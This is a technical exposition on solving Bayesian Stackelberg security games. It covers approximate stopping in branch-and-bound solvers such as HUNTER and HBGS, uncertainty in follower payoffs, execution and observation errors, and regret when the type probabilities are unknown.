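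The order does affect how the program applies the rule. HUNTER keeps its open nodes sorted by bound, so it compares the first node's bound with L and stops if the difference is at most e. HBGS visits leaves in a fixed order, so the highest remaining bound may belong to a much later leaf. The simplest method is to have HBGS solve a leaf only if its bound exceeds L + e. The search may then skip the optimal leaf, but the proof covers that case. In both algorithms, a permitted error saves no time until the search has found a feasible commitment.

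### Early stopping in HBGS and DOBSS

HBGS can also stop early in the restricted games, which include only some of the types. It then passes exact values for fewer assignments to the parent game. The other assignments keep their old bounds, and some infeasible ones stay on the restricted game's list because HBGS never tested them. The parent's bounds are therefore looser but still valid.

The two-target game can be part of a larger game with a third type that appears half the time. The leaf where type 1 attacks Target 1 and type 2 attacks Target 2 then contributes 0.5 × 0.5067 = 0.253 to the larger game's bounds if HBGS has solved that leaf, and 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 if it has not.

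The errors do not add up from level to level. If HBGS allows an error of 1 in every game of the tree, the final commitment is still within 1 of the optimum, because a parent uses only the upper bounds of its restricted games, not the values of their best commitments. However, the parent may have to solve more leaves.

DOBSS gets the same guarantee from its solver. A MILP solver tracks the value of the best integer solution found and the highest bound among its open nodes, and the proof above applies to these two numbers. The solver stops when the difference between them falls below a gap tolerance set by the user. Gurobi and CPLEX stop by default at a gap of 0.01 per cent of the best value, so even "exact" results from DOBSS usually have a tiny permitted error. The guarantee assumes the solver's arithmetic is reliable. Since optimal commitments usually leave some follower type indifferent,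 it is safer to compute the followers' responses to the returned commitment separately.

### The two-target game with an error of 0.07

With e = 0.07, HUNTER stops at the root after one linear program instead of three. The root relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.56 and the commitment x1 = 2/3, which is worth 0.5067. The difference, 0.053, is within the permitted error. This commitment is optimal, but the bound guarantees only that its value is within 0.053 of the optimum.

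HBGS-D stops after its first leaf, where both types attack Target 1 and the defender earns 0.5. The next leaf has a bound of 0.56, which is 0.06 higher, and the other two have negative bounds. HBGS-D therefore returns x1 = 1/2 and skips the leaf that contains the optimum. The defender earns 0.0067 less than at the optimum.

| Method | Value returned | Guaranteed error | Actual error | Linear programs with e = 0.07 | Linear programs when exact |
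|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUNTER | 0.5067 | 0.053 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| HBGS-D | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0067 | 5 | 6 |
| DOBSS | 0.5067 | 0 | 0 | 5 or 7 | 5 or 7 |

DOBSS saves no running time. If the solver branches on type 1 first, the better branch has a bound of 0.72, and no commitment is worth more than 0.5067. The gap therefore stays above 0.2 until the solver has solved both leaves in that branch, and by then the search is finished.

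The guaranteed error is the highest remaining bound minus the value found. It has two parts:

```
guaranteed error = (V* − L) + (highest remaining bound − V*)
```

The guaranteed error is the actual error plus the looseness of the bound. For HBGS-D, the guaranteed error of 0.06 is the sum of an actual error of 0.0067 and a looseness of 0.0533. Someone who stops the search early sees only the total. The guaranteed error can also be smaller than the permitted error, as it is for both HUNTER and HBGS-D, so a program should report both.

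Running time falls in steps as the permitted error grows. With e = 0.05, HUNTER's gap at the root is slightly too large for it to stop there, so it has to solve both remaining nodes, as it does for an exact solution.

### HBGS with six types and 50 actions

Jain and colleagues tested permitted errors of 1, 5 and 10 units on HBGS-F, the version with a binary tree of restricted games. The highest payoff was 100, so they describe these errors as 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Their largest games had six types and 50 actions per player, which gives 15.6 billion assignments.

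| Permitted error | Running time, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,727 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,639 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3,131 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 2,409 | 18.2 |

Finding an exact solution took about 12 hours, while finding one within 5 units took 52 minutes. Permitting an error of 1 unit saved 76 per cent of the exact running time. Raising the limit to 5 units saved another 17 per cent, and raising it from 5 to 10 saved less than 2 per cent more.

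Small errors save so much time because many leaves have bounds just above the optimum. An exact search must solve every feasible leaf whose bound exceeds the optimum, but a search with a permitted error can skip those whose bounds exceed it only slightly. Suppose six types are equally likely and each type's bounds fall by equal steps from one action on its list to the next. The number of leaves at most t steps below the highest bound is then C(t + 6, 6), which is 8,008 for t = 10 and 230,230 for t = 20. If the optimum lies 20 steps below the highest bound, an error of ten steps removes 97 per cent of the 230,230 leaves. Real bounds are less regular, but the number of combinations also rises steeply.

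With 5 units of error permitted, the largest actual loss in any setting was below 2 per cent. Jain and colleagues do not say what this is a percentage of, but the loss would be less than 2 units whether they divided by the optimum or by the highest payoff. Measuring the actual loss requires finding the optimum, which takes 12 hours per game at the largest size. On games too large to solve exactly, the user knows only the guaranteed maximum error.

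Jain and colleagues also write that an approximation of "even 1%" can make the algorithms ten times as fast. In the largest games, the speedup was only 4.1 with a permitted error of 1 unit, and it did not exceed ten until the permitted error reached 5 units. The claim fits the data better if the 1 per cent refers to the actual loss rather than the permitted error. In their abstract, they give the loss as 1 to 2 per cent of "practical solution quality", which matches the measured loss with 5 units permitted.

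They do not say whether HBGS also stopped early in the restricted games. In their tests with five types, these games took almost 40 per cent of the running time. If the share had been the same with six types, stopping early only in the full game could have made HBGS at most 2.5 times as fast. A speedup of 18 means either that HBGS also stopped early in the restricted games or that those games took less than 6 per cent of the running time. The second is possible because a sixth type multiplies the number of leaves in the full game by 50 but only about doubles the number in the restricted games.

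DOBSS did not have the same error allowance in these experiments. Comparing HBGS with a permitted error of 5 units to DOBSS without one would exaggerate HBGS's advantage, because the DOBSS solver would also stop earlier with a larger gap tolerance.

### HUNTER with 100 types

Yin and Tambe ran HUNTER on games with five actions per player and 50, 100 or 150 types, with payoffs between −100 and 100 and permitted errors from 0 to 10. With 100 types, HUNTER took 178 seconds to find the exact solution but under 30 seconds to find a commitment within 5 of the optimum, about a sixfold speedup. The exact search visited 1,596 nodes on average, so the shorter search visited fewer than 270 if the time per node stayed the same.

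The average optimum in these games was 60.2, so an error of 5 is about 8 per cent of what the leader could earn. Yin and Tambe do not report the actual loss, which was probably smaller than the permitted error, as it was for HBGS.

With a permitted error of 5 units, HUNTER ran six times as fast as its exact search and HBGS fourteen times as fast. This difference does not show that HBGS makes better use of the permitted error, because HBGS was tested on games with few types and many actions, and HUNTER on games with many types and few actions. HBGS also had more time to save, since its exact search took 12 hours.

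### Additive and relative error

All the errors so far are additive limits on the difference V* − L. A relative error limits this difference as a share of the optimum. In the HUNTER tests, an error of 5 is 5 per cent of the highest payoff, 2.5 per cent of the range of payoffs and 8 per cent of the average optimum, so a percentage error is ambiguous unless its base is stated.

An additive guarantee implies a relative one if L is positive. The optimum is at most L + e, so the loss as a share of the optimum is at most

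```
e / (L + e)
```

In the two-target game, HBGS-D stops with L = 0.5 and a guaranteed error of at most 0.06, so its loss is at most 0.06/0.56, or 10.7 per cent, of the optimum. The actual loss is 1.3 per cent.

Relative error depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the defender's payoffs does not change which commitment is best, because every commitment gains the same amount. The additive guarantee stays at 0.06, but the relative guarantee falls from 10.7 to 3.8 per cent. If the optimum is zero or negative, relative error is not meaningful. This can happen in security games, where the defender's payoffs are often losses. In 30 random security games that Yin and Tambe used for another test, the best values found ranged from −26 to 17.

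Multiplying all payoffs by 10 leaves the relative error the same but makes the additive error ten times as large. An additive tolerance of 1 is therefore strict when payoffs go up to 1,000 and useless when they go up to 1.

Researchers use both relative and absolute tolerances. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) studies a defender who can pay to change the payoffs before a security game starts, and its experiments ran Gurobi until it reached a relative gap of 1 per cent or 15 minutes had passed. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* combined the two tolerances to test whether two exact methods agreed. It allowed a difference of one millionth of the larger value, or one millionth in absolute terms if both values were below 1. All 50 pairs of runs passed, and on the largest games the integer program was about 1,439 times as fast as solving a linear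 program for every assignment. A combined tolerance avoids the problem that a relative tolerance has when the optimum is near zero, but it still depends on the units of the payoffs.

### Finding the optimum and proving it

An exact solution can take much longer to compute than a good one because the search can find a good commitment at a single leaf, but it must account for every leaf in the tree to prove that a commitment is optimal.

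In best-first search, nearly all the work goes into proving that the solution is optimal. HUNTER always expands the open node with the highest bound. Until it finds the optimum, some open node contains an optimal leaf, so the highest bound is at least the optimal value V*. After that, it expands only nodes with bounds above V*. Every node it expands therefore has a bound of at least V*, and a search given the optimal commitment at the start would still have to expand all the nodes with bounds above V*.

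Depth-first search also expands nodes whose bounds are lower, because it has not yet found a value good enough to discard them. That probably explains why it explored about twice as many nodes in the larger HUNTER tests.

If the search has already found an optimal commitment, a permitted error of e saves it from expanding nodes with bounds between V* and V* + e, where V* is the optimal value. If its best commitment is d below the optimum, it can skip only nodes with bounds up to V* + e − d. Finding a better commitment early therefore lets the search skip nodes with looser bounds. For example, when e is 5 and the best commitment is 1 below the optimum, the search can stop once the highest remaining bound is within 4 of the optimum.

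Later experiments also suggest that lowering the upper bound is the slow part. In one of their tests on games with a security budget, Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues found that this step, rather than finding good commitments, was the main cause of delay in the slowest runs. In *Designing the Game to Play*, branch and bound starts from a greedy solution whose value was on average only 0.39 per cent from the optimum.

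### Why the theorem still holds

Directly after their claim about the tenfold speedup, Jain and colleagues cite the theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of S^(1−ε) unless P = NP. This placement makes the savings and the theorem seem to conflict more than they do. They also use ε for the permitted error in the sentence before the theorem, but in the theorem ε is part of an exponent.

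The theorem limits what an algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time on every game. Branch and bound guarantees its error on every game, but it runs until the bounds are close enough, which may take exponentially long on a hard game.

The theorem also doesn't cover the test games, because it applies only when the numbers of types and leader actions grow together. The HUNTER games had five leader actions, and the HBGS games in the table had six types. Random payoffs probably made the games even easier.

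In games that encode the independent set problem, even a large permitted error may not let HUNTER stop at the root. For a graph with 100 vertices and three edges at each vertex, the optimum is at most 0.5 and HUNTER's bound at the root is at least 0.97. Even if HUNTER had already found the optimal commitment, it could not stop at the root unless the permitted error was at least 0.47, which is almost the most the leader could earn.

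### Guarantees without a full search

The stopping rule applies to a commitment from any source, such as a fast heuristic. A user can compute the commitment's true value and solve HUNTER's root relaxation once for an upper bound on the optimum. The commitment's loss is at most the difference between the two. In the two-target game, a cautious defender who chooses x1 = 0.6 earns 0.472, and the root bound of 0.56 shows that this is within 0.088 of the optimum. The actual loss is 0.035.

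This would be useful for methods such as STACKGRAD, from *Gradient Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* by Amin, Singh and Wellman. STACKGRAD limits the defender to a family of strategies with adjustable parameters, such as those that assign each guard independently. It also replaces each attacker's exact best response with a smooth one, in which the attacker is more likely, but not certain, to choose better targets. The smoothing lets the algorithm calculate which small changes to the parameters would help.

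At each step, STACKGRAD draws random attacker types, placements and targets, estimates this direction and moves the parameters a little. The running time of a step does not depend on the number of types, and after T steps the gap between the expected value and a local maximum is at most proportional to 1/√T. However, the best strategy may lie outside the family, or the algorithm may settle on a poor local maximum. Amin and colleagues report payoffs almost equal to the optimum on games that an exact solver could handle. They measure quality as the ratio of the two payoffs, assuming that the defender's payoffs are not negative and that the optimum is positive. On larger games the ratio is unknown, but an upper bound from a relaxation could replace the optimum.

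The quality of such a certificate depends on the root bound. Casorrán and colleagues measured the percentage by which the root bounds of three programs for security games exceeded the optimum.

| Program | Uniform payoffs | Some large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 241.3 | 168.4 |
| SDOBSS | 38.9 | 18.7 |
| MIP-p-S | 3.1 | 0.35 |

If the leader accepted an error of 5 per cent, a solver using MIP-p-S that already had a near-optimal commitment could often stop at the root. A solver using ERASER would have to branch until its bound had fallen by more than half, however good its commitment was. ERASER was still the fastest of the three formulations at finding the exact optimum on most of the easier games. A permitted error might reverse that order, but Casorrán and colleagues did not test this.

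### Stopping at a time limit

A user can also fix the running time and accept whatever gap remains. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) reports such gaps for a related problem, in which two followers play an equilibrium with each other and the leader assumes they will choose the one worst for it. The best branch-and-bound method solved every game with up to 25 actions per player. With 30 actions, it solved 47 per cent within an hour, and the average remaining gap was 3.8 per cent. The general-purpose solver BARON, applied to a single nonlinear program, had an average gap of 54.8 per cent after an hour on games with 16 actions.

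A time limit also suits games whose difficulty varies widely. In one test by Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues, the strengthened program solved 80 per cent of the games in under 170 seconds each, but reaching 90 per cent took up to 640 seconds per game. A user cannot easily tell in advance which games will be slow, but can always check the gap when time runs out.

These later studies give the gap at the root or at the time limit, and none tracks it throughout a run on Bayesian games with dozens of types. The closest data are still the running times that Jain et al. and Yin and Tambe reported for several permitted errors.

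## What if the follower's payoffs vary continuously?

The methods so far need a list of follower types, but security experts rarely think in lists. An expert may believe that a target is worth between 6 and 8 to an attacker, or that its value follows a bell curve around 7. Each possible value is a separate type, so the game has infinitely many types and no search can branch on all of them. A common shortcut is to replace the range with its average or with a few representative types, but either can greatly reduce the leader's payoff.

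### One uncertain payoff

In the two-target game, the attacker types differ only in r, the payoff from a successful attack on Target 2, which is 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. Suppose instead that r can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. An attacker expects 1 − 2·x1 from Target 1 and x1·r − (1 − x1) from Target 2, so he attacks Target 1 as long as

```
x1 ≤ 2 / (3 + r)
```

This border moves from 2/3 for r = 0 to 1/2 for r = 1. For x1 between 1/2 and 2/3, the share of attackers who choose Target 1 is 2/x1 − 3, and the defender's expected utility is 10 − 11·x1 − 2/x1. This utility falls from 0.5 at x1 = 1/2 to −0.33 at x1 = 2/3, so the best commitment is x1 = 1/2.

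A defender who plans for the average attacker, with r = 0.5, would choose x1 = 0.571 and expect to earn 0.571. But this choice makes the average attacker exactly indifferent between the targets, so the half of attackers with a higher r choose Target 2, and the defender earns only 0.214. Guarding each target half the time earns 0.5 and requires no calculation.

### Payoffs as distributions

In 2011, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, built a model of this kind for security games. The defender knows its own payoffs exactly. For each target, it has one probability distribution for the attacker's payoff if the target is guarded and another if it is not. Because payoffs are random, the attacker's choice is random too. Let a_t(x) be the probability that target t offers the attacker the highest expected payoff when the defender commits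 to x. The defender maximises

```
Σ_t a_t(x) · (its expected payoff from an attack on t)
```

In the example above, a_1 is 2/x1 − 3. With more targets, a_t is an integral over the payoffs that target t might offer, where the density of each payoff is multiplied by the probability that every other target offers less. This product treats the targets' payoffs as independent. That is doubtful if the expert is mainly uncertain about, say, how much attackers care about casualties, because this would raise or lower the value of many targets together.

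The integral has no usable closed form, so the defender has to estimate a_t and then search for a good x. Kiekintveld and his co-authors tried five methods.

- Sampled Bayesian ERASER (SBE) draws a few attacker types at random, treats them as equally likely, and solves the resulting finite game exactly with an integer program.
- Sampled Replicator Dynamics (SRD) is a local search. It repeatedly shifts coverage towards the targets where a guard would earn the defender most, and restarts at random to escape poor local optima.
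- Greedy Monte Carlo (GMC) starts with no coverage and adds it in small increments, each time to the target where it helps the defender most. For every sampled type it stores the best and second-best targets, so it can quickly find which types an increment would drive elsewhere.
- BRASS assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and maximises the defender's payoff in the worst of these cases.
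- Decoupled Target Sets (DTS) adds targets to the problem one at a time. It assumes that coverage on a third target does not affect how attackers divide between the first two, which is not always true.

Only SBE solves its finite game to proven optimality. GMC and SRD can use thousands of sampled types because they give up that proof.

### What using few types costs

The first experiments had five targets, one guard and 100 random games for each level of uncertainty. The researchers tested every strategy against 100,000 newly sampled attackers. Their baselines were equal coverage of all targets and the exact solution for an attacker with average payoffs.

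The average-payoff baseline did very badly, often earning less than equal coverage, as in the two-target example. SBE did somewhat better, but its integer program could handle at most seven types. The other four methods beat SBE at every level of uncertainty. On any single game, the best and worst of these four almost always differed by less than 0.05, with average payoffs around 4. GMC was the best in more than 90 per cent of the games. The close agreement among four such different methods suggests that all were near the optimum, though none of them proves it.

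Even after ten seconds, SBE still did worse than every tested setting of GMC, SRD and DTS. BRASS ran equally fast for every ε, but its solution quality depended heavily on ε, and the best ε varied with the amount of uncertainty. In the two-target example, starting from the average attacker, ε = 0 earns the defender 0.214, the same as the naive plan. Setting ε = 0.25 earns the optimal 0.5, while ε = 1 makes the defender so cautious that it earns only 0.333.

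On games with up to 100 targets and one guard for every five targets, GMC was clearly the best even at its low-effort setting. It was weaker on finite games with very few types. The original greedy rule performed poorly in a test against known optima, and Kiekintveld and colleagues had to modify it. With few types, a small change in coverage makes either no attackers or a large share of them switch targets, so the effect of one increment is a poor predictor of the effect of the next. With thousands of types, the defender's utility changes gradually, and a local search can follow it.

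### Sampling with HUNTER

SBE's limit of seven types came from its solver, not from the idea of sampling. Yin and Tambe revived the idea a year later with HUNTER, under the name sample average approximation, a standard technique for optimisation under continuous uncertainty. It takes three steps:

1. Draw S complete sets of payoffs from the distribution.
2. Make each set a follower type with probability 1/S.
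3. Solve the resulting Bayesian Stackelberg game.

Each draw is a whole payoff matrix, so the payoffs of different targets can be correlated, and the game need not be a security game.

The two-target example shows the effect of the number of samples. Suppose the S sampled values of r are evenly spread, at 1/(S + 1), 2/(S + 1), up to S/(S + 1). The exact solution of the sampled game then sets x1 at the border of the type with the highest r, so every sampled type attacks Target 1 and the defender seems to earn x1.

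| Sampled types | x1 chosen, and value in the sampled game | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.383 |
| 7 | 0.516 | 0.448 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.481 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.496 |

The true optimum is 0.5. Every row solves its sampled game exactly, yet the defender's loss ranges from 0.286 to 0.004.

### Search error and sampling error

HUNTER certifies its answer only for the sampled game. Let U(x) be the true expected utility of a commitment, U_S(x) its average over the S sampled types, x* the true best commitment, and x' the one that HUNTER returns. The defender's loss splits into three parts:

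```
U(x*) − U(x') = [U(x*) − U_S(x*)] + [U_S(x*) − U_S(x')] + [U_S(x') − U(x')]
```

The middle part is at most the search gap, which is the most HUNTER's error can be on the sampled game. The first and last parts come from sampling, and HUNTER gives no bound on them. The first averages zero over many sets of samples, since x* doesn't depend on the samples. The last tends to be positive because the search picked x' for doing well on these samples. With three sampled types in the table, the parts are 0, −0.033 and 0.15, which add up to the loss of 0.117.

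A user can still estimate the sampling error. The optimum of any sampled game is at least U_S(x*), whose average is U(x*), so the average optimum over many sets of samples is at least the true optimum. This is why every sampled value in the table exceeds 0.5. Evaluating x' on a large fresh sample gives its true value with little error. Subtracting that value from the average optimum estimates the most that the defender could be losing by playing x'. If HUNTER stops early, the user should average its upper bounds instead of the values it found.

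Yin and Tambe cite a result that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the number of dimensions of x. But sampling error typically shrinks as 1/√S, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. HUNTER's running time grew roughly as the cube of the number of types between 50 and 200, and at that rate four times as many samples would take about 64 times as long. A user with limited time has to divide it between using more samples and narrowing the search gap.

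### Errors in execution and observation

The defender's execution of x and the attacker's observation of it can also vary continuously. An emergency may call a patrol away, so that the defender carries out a slightly different strategy, and an attacker may miss a patrol or mistake a passing car for one. Yin and Tambe show that, once sampled, these errors are equivalent to changes in the payoffs.

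Suppose that in one sample the defender actually plays x_i + f_i and the attacker observes x_i + g_i. The defender's payoff depends on what it really does, and the attacker's choice depends on what he sees. Because the probabilities x_i sum to 1, the same sample without any errors has the payoffs

```
R'(i, j) = R(i, j) + Σ_k f_k R(k, j)
C'(i, j) = C(i, j) + Σ_k g_k C(k, j)
```

Each error adds a constant to every entry in a column. Yin and Tambe also allow errors that scale with x, such as one patrol in 20 failing to appear.

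If type 1 in the two-target game sees x1 as 0.05 lower than it is, his payoffs for attacking Target 1 change from −1 and 1 to −0.9 and 1.1, and those for Target 2 change from 0 and −1 to −0.05 and −1.05. He is then indifferent at x1 = 0.717 instead of 0.667, which is 0.05 higher, as expected.

Such errors matter most at exact optima. With the original two types, the defender earns 0.5067 at x1 = 2/3. If attackers misjudge x1 very slightly, with over- and underestimates equally likely, type 1 attacks Target 2 half the time and the defender's utility drops to 0.087. If the misjudgment is uniform up to 0.05 either way, the best commitment is x1 = 0.617, which earns 0.481. Solving a sampled game gives roughly this strategy because its types include attackers who overestimate coverage.

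The formulas are linear, so errors can push the estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1. If the defender never guards a target, some samples will give a negative probability that it is guarded.

### BRASS and RECON

An alternative, BRASS, plans for the worst error instead of the average one. It came from work on human adversaries. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) argue in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that people depart from the best response because they reason imperfectly and see only part of the leader's strategy, and that no probability distribution over these departures is available. They therefore optimise against the response that is worst for the leader among those within a tolerance of the follower's best. Kiekintveld and his co-authors interpret the same program as a way to handle uncertain payoffs. If every payoff may be up to ε/2 above or below its estimate, the attacker's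 true favourite can be any target whose estimated value is within ε of the best.

*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, by Yin, Jain and colleagues, presents RECON, which assumes only a maximum execution error α and a maximum observation error β for each target. The attacker may choose any target that some error within these bounds would make look best. The defender maximises its lowest payoff over those targets by solving a mixed-integer program with binary variables for each target.

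In their example, the attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and −1 from a guarded one. The defender gets 10 if the attacker chooses the first target when it is guarded and 0 when it is not. At the second target, the defender gets 0 and −10. With one guard, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium protects each target half the time, the attacker breaks the tie by choosing the first, and the defender earns 5. The slightest misperception can send the attacker to the second target, where the defender earns −5. With β = 0.1 and no execution error, RECON protects the first target slightly less than 40 per cent of the time and the second slightly more than 60. The attacker then always chooses the first, and the defender earns almost 4.

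Protecting against the error lowers the leader's payoff by 10β here, so the loss vanishes as the error does. Gan and colleagues prove a similar bound for all games that meet a mild condition. If the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of his best, the leader's guaranteed payoff falls by at most a constant times δ when δ is small. The result also covers small errors in payoffs or observations, because they still leave the follower choosing a nearly optimal action.

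On random games with 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1, RECON guaranteed the defender −0.7 on average. The strategy that ignores errors had a worst case of −8.0, and a strategy designed for an attack on any target guaranteed −4.1. RECON took 3,948 seconds to solve these games, but only 22 seconds when a fast heuristic first supplied a good strategy as a lower bound.

Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with BRASS and RECON on 30 random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. Execution and observation errors were uniformly distributed, each up to 0.1. They ran HUNTER on 20 sets of samples for each game and kept the best result, and ran BRASS and RECON with 20 parameter settings each. They then estimated the value of each strategy from 10,000 new samples.

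| | Against BRASS | Against RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the other method | −5.2 | −5.1 |
| HUNTER with 20 samples: games won | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average gain | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| HUNTER with 100 samples: games won | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average gain | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Largest gain | 3.3 | 4.4 |

HUNTER optimises the average over the distribution used in the test, while RECON protects against the worst error without using the distribution. The test therefore measures the gain from knowing the distribution, which was consistent but small. Going from 20 to 100 samples added only 0.2, so the sampling error was already small. In these games, a search gap of 5 could have eliminated HUNTER's whole advantage.

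Sampling also works with discrete types. Each original type becomes a group of samples that split its probability, so five types with 20 samples each give a game with 100 types. The table shows HUNTER's average running times in seconds on five-target games with errors of this kind.

| Original types | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 samples each** | 4.9 | 12.8 | 29.3 | 54.8 |
| **20 samples each** | 32.4 | 74.6 | 232.8 | 556.5 |

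Three types with 20 samples each and six types with 10 samples each both give a game with 60 types, but the first game took 32 seconds to solve and the second took 55. Samples of the same type have similar payoffs and often respond alike, which probably makes the first game easier to solve.

### Dropping the probabilities

Distributions are hard to elicit, and the sampled game is still NP-hard. With interval methods, the expert gives only the lowest and highest value of each attacker payoff. *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld and Kreinovich) gave a polynomial-time approximation for a version of this problem, and *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) developed the approach further.

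For a given coverage, each target offers the attacker a range of expected payoffs. Let R be the highest of the lower ends, which is the least that he can be sure of getting from his best target. He might attack any target whose upper end is at least R, and the defender wants the worst of these attacks to be as good for it as possible. The algorithm guesses a payoff D and checks whether the defender can guarantee it:

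1. Pick a target to determine R, and give it just enough coverage for the defender to earn D if the attacker strikes there.
2. For every other target, find the coverage that would earn the defender D there, and the coverage that would push the target's upper end below R. Use the smaller of the two, and add more if the target's lower end would otherwise exceed R.
3. If the total coverage is no more than the number of guards, D is achievable. Otherwise, try another target in the first step.

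If no target works, D is too high. The algorithm then halves the range of possible values of D and checks again. With n targets, each check takes about n² steps, and each further decimal place of accuracy takes three or four more checks. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time the equivalent integer program needed for games with 300.

This speed depends on the structure of security games in which any guard can protect any target. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm for general games can approximate the worst-case optimum in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/error.

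In the two-target game, the interval method with r between 0 and 1 sets x1 just below 1/2 and guarantees the defender almost 0.5, whatever the distribution of r. This choice is optimal if r is uniform. If r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, choosing x1 = 2/3 earns 2/3 − p, which is better than 0.5 only when p is below 1/6. With the original probability of 0.16, knowing the probabilities adds only 0.0067. If type 2 appeared only 1 per cent of the time, the interval method's choice would still be based on an interval that includes him, and the defender would earn 0.5 instead of 0.657.

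An interval can also approximate a known distribution. In the 2013 paper, Kiekintveld and colleagues centred each interval on the mean, set its width as a multiple of the standard deviation, and tried eight multiples. This beat GMC for uniform distributions, clearly on larger games, but GMC was slightly better for bell curves. An interval can cover the full range of a uniform distribution, but a bell curve has no highest or lowest value, so any interval ignores some attackers or covers very unlikely ones. The accuracy guarantee applies only to the interval game, not to the average payoff under the distribution.

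### Choosing a method

Payoff intervals suit a defender who knows only ranges, has thousands of targets, or cannot tolerate a bad outcome even if it is unlikely. RECON suits a defender who is mainly concerned with errors in execution and observation and knows only how large those errors can be. Both give up payoff unnecessarily when the worst case is rare and the defender has good reason to think so.

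With a credible distribution over the follower's payoffs, sampling is the better choice, and the size of the game decides the solver. HUNTER's tests with sampled errors stopped at five targets and 120 types. It suits small games, general games without security structure, and games that mix known groups of attackers with continuous uncertainty. For dozens of targets, GMC is the practical option. It can handle thousands of samples but gives no bound on its search error. Yin and Tambe did not compare HUNTER with GMC, so it is unclear whether solving 100 types exactly beats solving 10,000 greedily. A user can check this for a particular game by evaluating both strategies on the same large set of fresh samples.

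## What if the leader does not know how likely each type is?

Every method so far needs the type probabilities p_s, and even HUNTER needs a distribution to sample from. In the two-target game, the best commitment changes from x1 = 2/3 to x1 = 1/2 when type 2's probability passes 1/6, so a defender who believes it is 0.17 when it is 0.16 will choose wrongly. A leader can correct such a belief only by playing the game many times and learning from what happens.

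### The repeated game and regret

The repeated game has T rounds. In each round the leader commits to some x_t, chance draws a new follower type from the same unknown probabilities, and the follower plays a best response to x_t without thinking about later rounds. Let U(x) be the leader's true expected utility and x* the best commitment. The leader's regret is the total it loses by not playing x* from the start:

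```
regret = Σ_t [U(x*) − U(x_t)]
```

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average loss per round goes to zero. If regret grows as √T, the average loss falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

What the leader can learn depends on what it sees after each round. With type feedback, it learns the follower's type, as when the police identify an attacker afterwards. With action feedback, it sees only what the follower did. If the leader knows each type's payoffs, it can work out the action from the type, but not always the type from the action. In the two-target game, both types attack Target 1 when x1 = 1/2, so the leader learns nothing about the type from the attack. When x1 = 2/3, only type 2 attacks Target 2, so the leader can tell the type from the target attacked.

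### When the leader sees the type

Personnat and colleagues assume that the leader knows every type's payoffs but not the probabilities. With type feedback, their algorithm counts how often each type has appeared and plays the commitment that is best for those frequencies. The leader never needs to experiment, because it learns the type whatever it plays.

In the two-target game, the defender plays x1 = 2/3 while type 2's share of past attacks is below 1/6, and x1 = 1/2 otherwise. By a normal approximation, the share is on the wrong side of 1/6 in about 1,500 rounds on average, however long the game lasts. Each such round adds 0.0067 to the regret, so the total regret levels off at about 10, which is what the defender earns in 20 rounds.

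For a game with one follower, Personnat and colleagues bound the regret in two ways. One uses the error in the estimated probabilities. After t rounds, the estimated distribution differs from the true one by about √(S/t), and the loss in a round is at most a constant times this difference. Adding these losses over T rounds gives a regret bound of order √(S·T).

The other way uses the best-response regions, each of which is the set of commitments that induce one feasible assignment. The leader needs only an accurate value for each commitment, not accurate probabilities. Inside a region, utility is linear in x, so t samples give the value of every commitment there to within about √(N/t). The risk of a bad estimate in some region adds up over the regions, but guarding against it widens the error margin only with the logarithm of the number of regions. That number is at most of order (S·J²)^N,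 so its logarithm is at most about N·log(S·J²), and the regret is of order √(N·T·log(S·J·T)).

With five leader actions, five follower actions and 10,000 rounds, N·log(S·J·T) is about 81 for 200 types, so this bound is better than the one based on S. For 50 types it is about 74, so the bound based on S is better. These comparisons ignore the constants in both bounds.

The paper also covers games with F followers, each with its own type, whose payoffs do not depend on what the other followers do. This gives S^F combinations of types, but the number of regions grows only polynomially with F. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

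| | One follower | F followers |
|---|---|---|
| Type feedback, any distribution | √(min{N, S}·T) | √(min{N, S^F}·T) |
| Type feedback, independent types | √(min{N, S}·T) | √(min{N, F·S}·T) |
| Action feedback | min{√(N·(S·J²)^N), S}·√T | min{√(N·(F·S·J²)^N), S^F}·√T |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(min{N, S}·T) | √(min{N, F·S}·T) |

The lower bound comes from a game in which types come in pairs and the leader has one action per type. A follower plays "Good", which earns the leader 1, if the leader gives the action for the follower's type more probability than the action for the other type in the pair. Otherwise the follower plays "Bad", which earns the leader 0. One type in each pair is slightly more common, with probability (1 + ε)/S against (1 − ε)/S, and the leader needs about S/ε² rounds to work out which type to favour in every pair. With ε = √(S/T), the leader stays unsure for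 the whole game and loses about ε per round, or √(S·T) in total. This ε is chosen because a larger one would be easier to detect and a smaller one would reduce the loss per round.

### When the leader sees only the action

With action feedback, a leader who always plays the commitment that looks best may never correct a wrong estimate of the type probabilities. Suppose the defender overestimates the probability of type 2 early on and switches to x1 = 1/2. Every attacker then strikes Target 1, so the estimate never changes and the defender loses the same amount in every remaining round.

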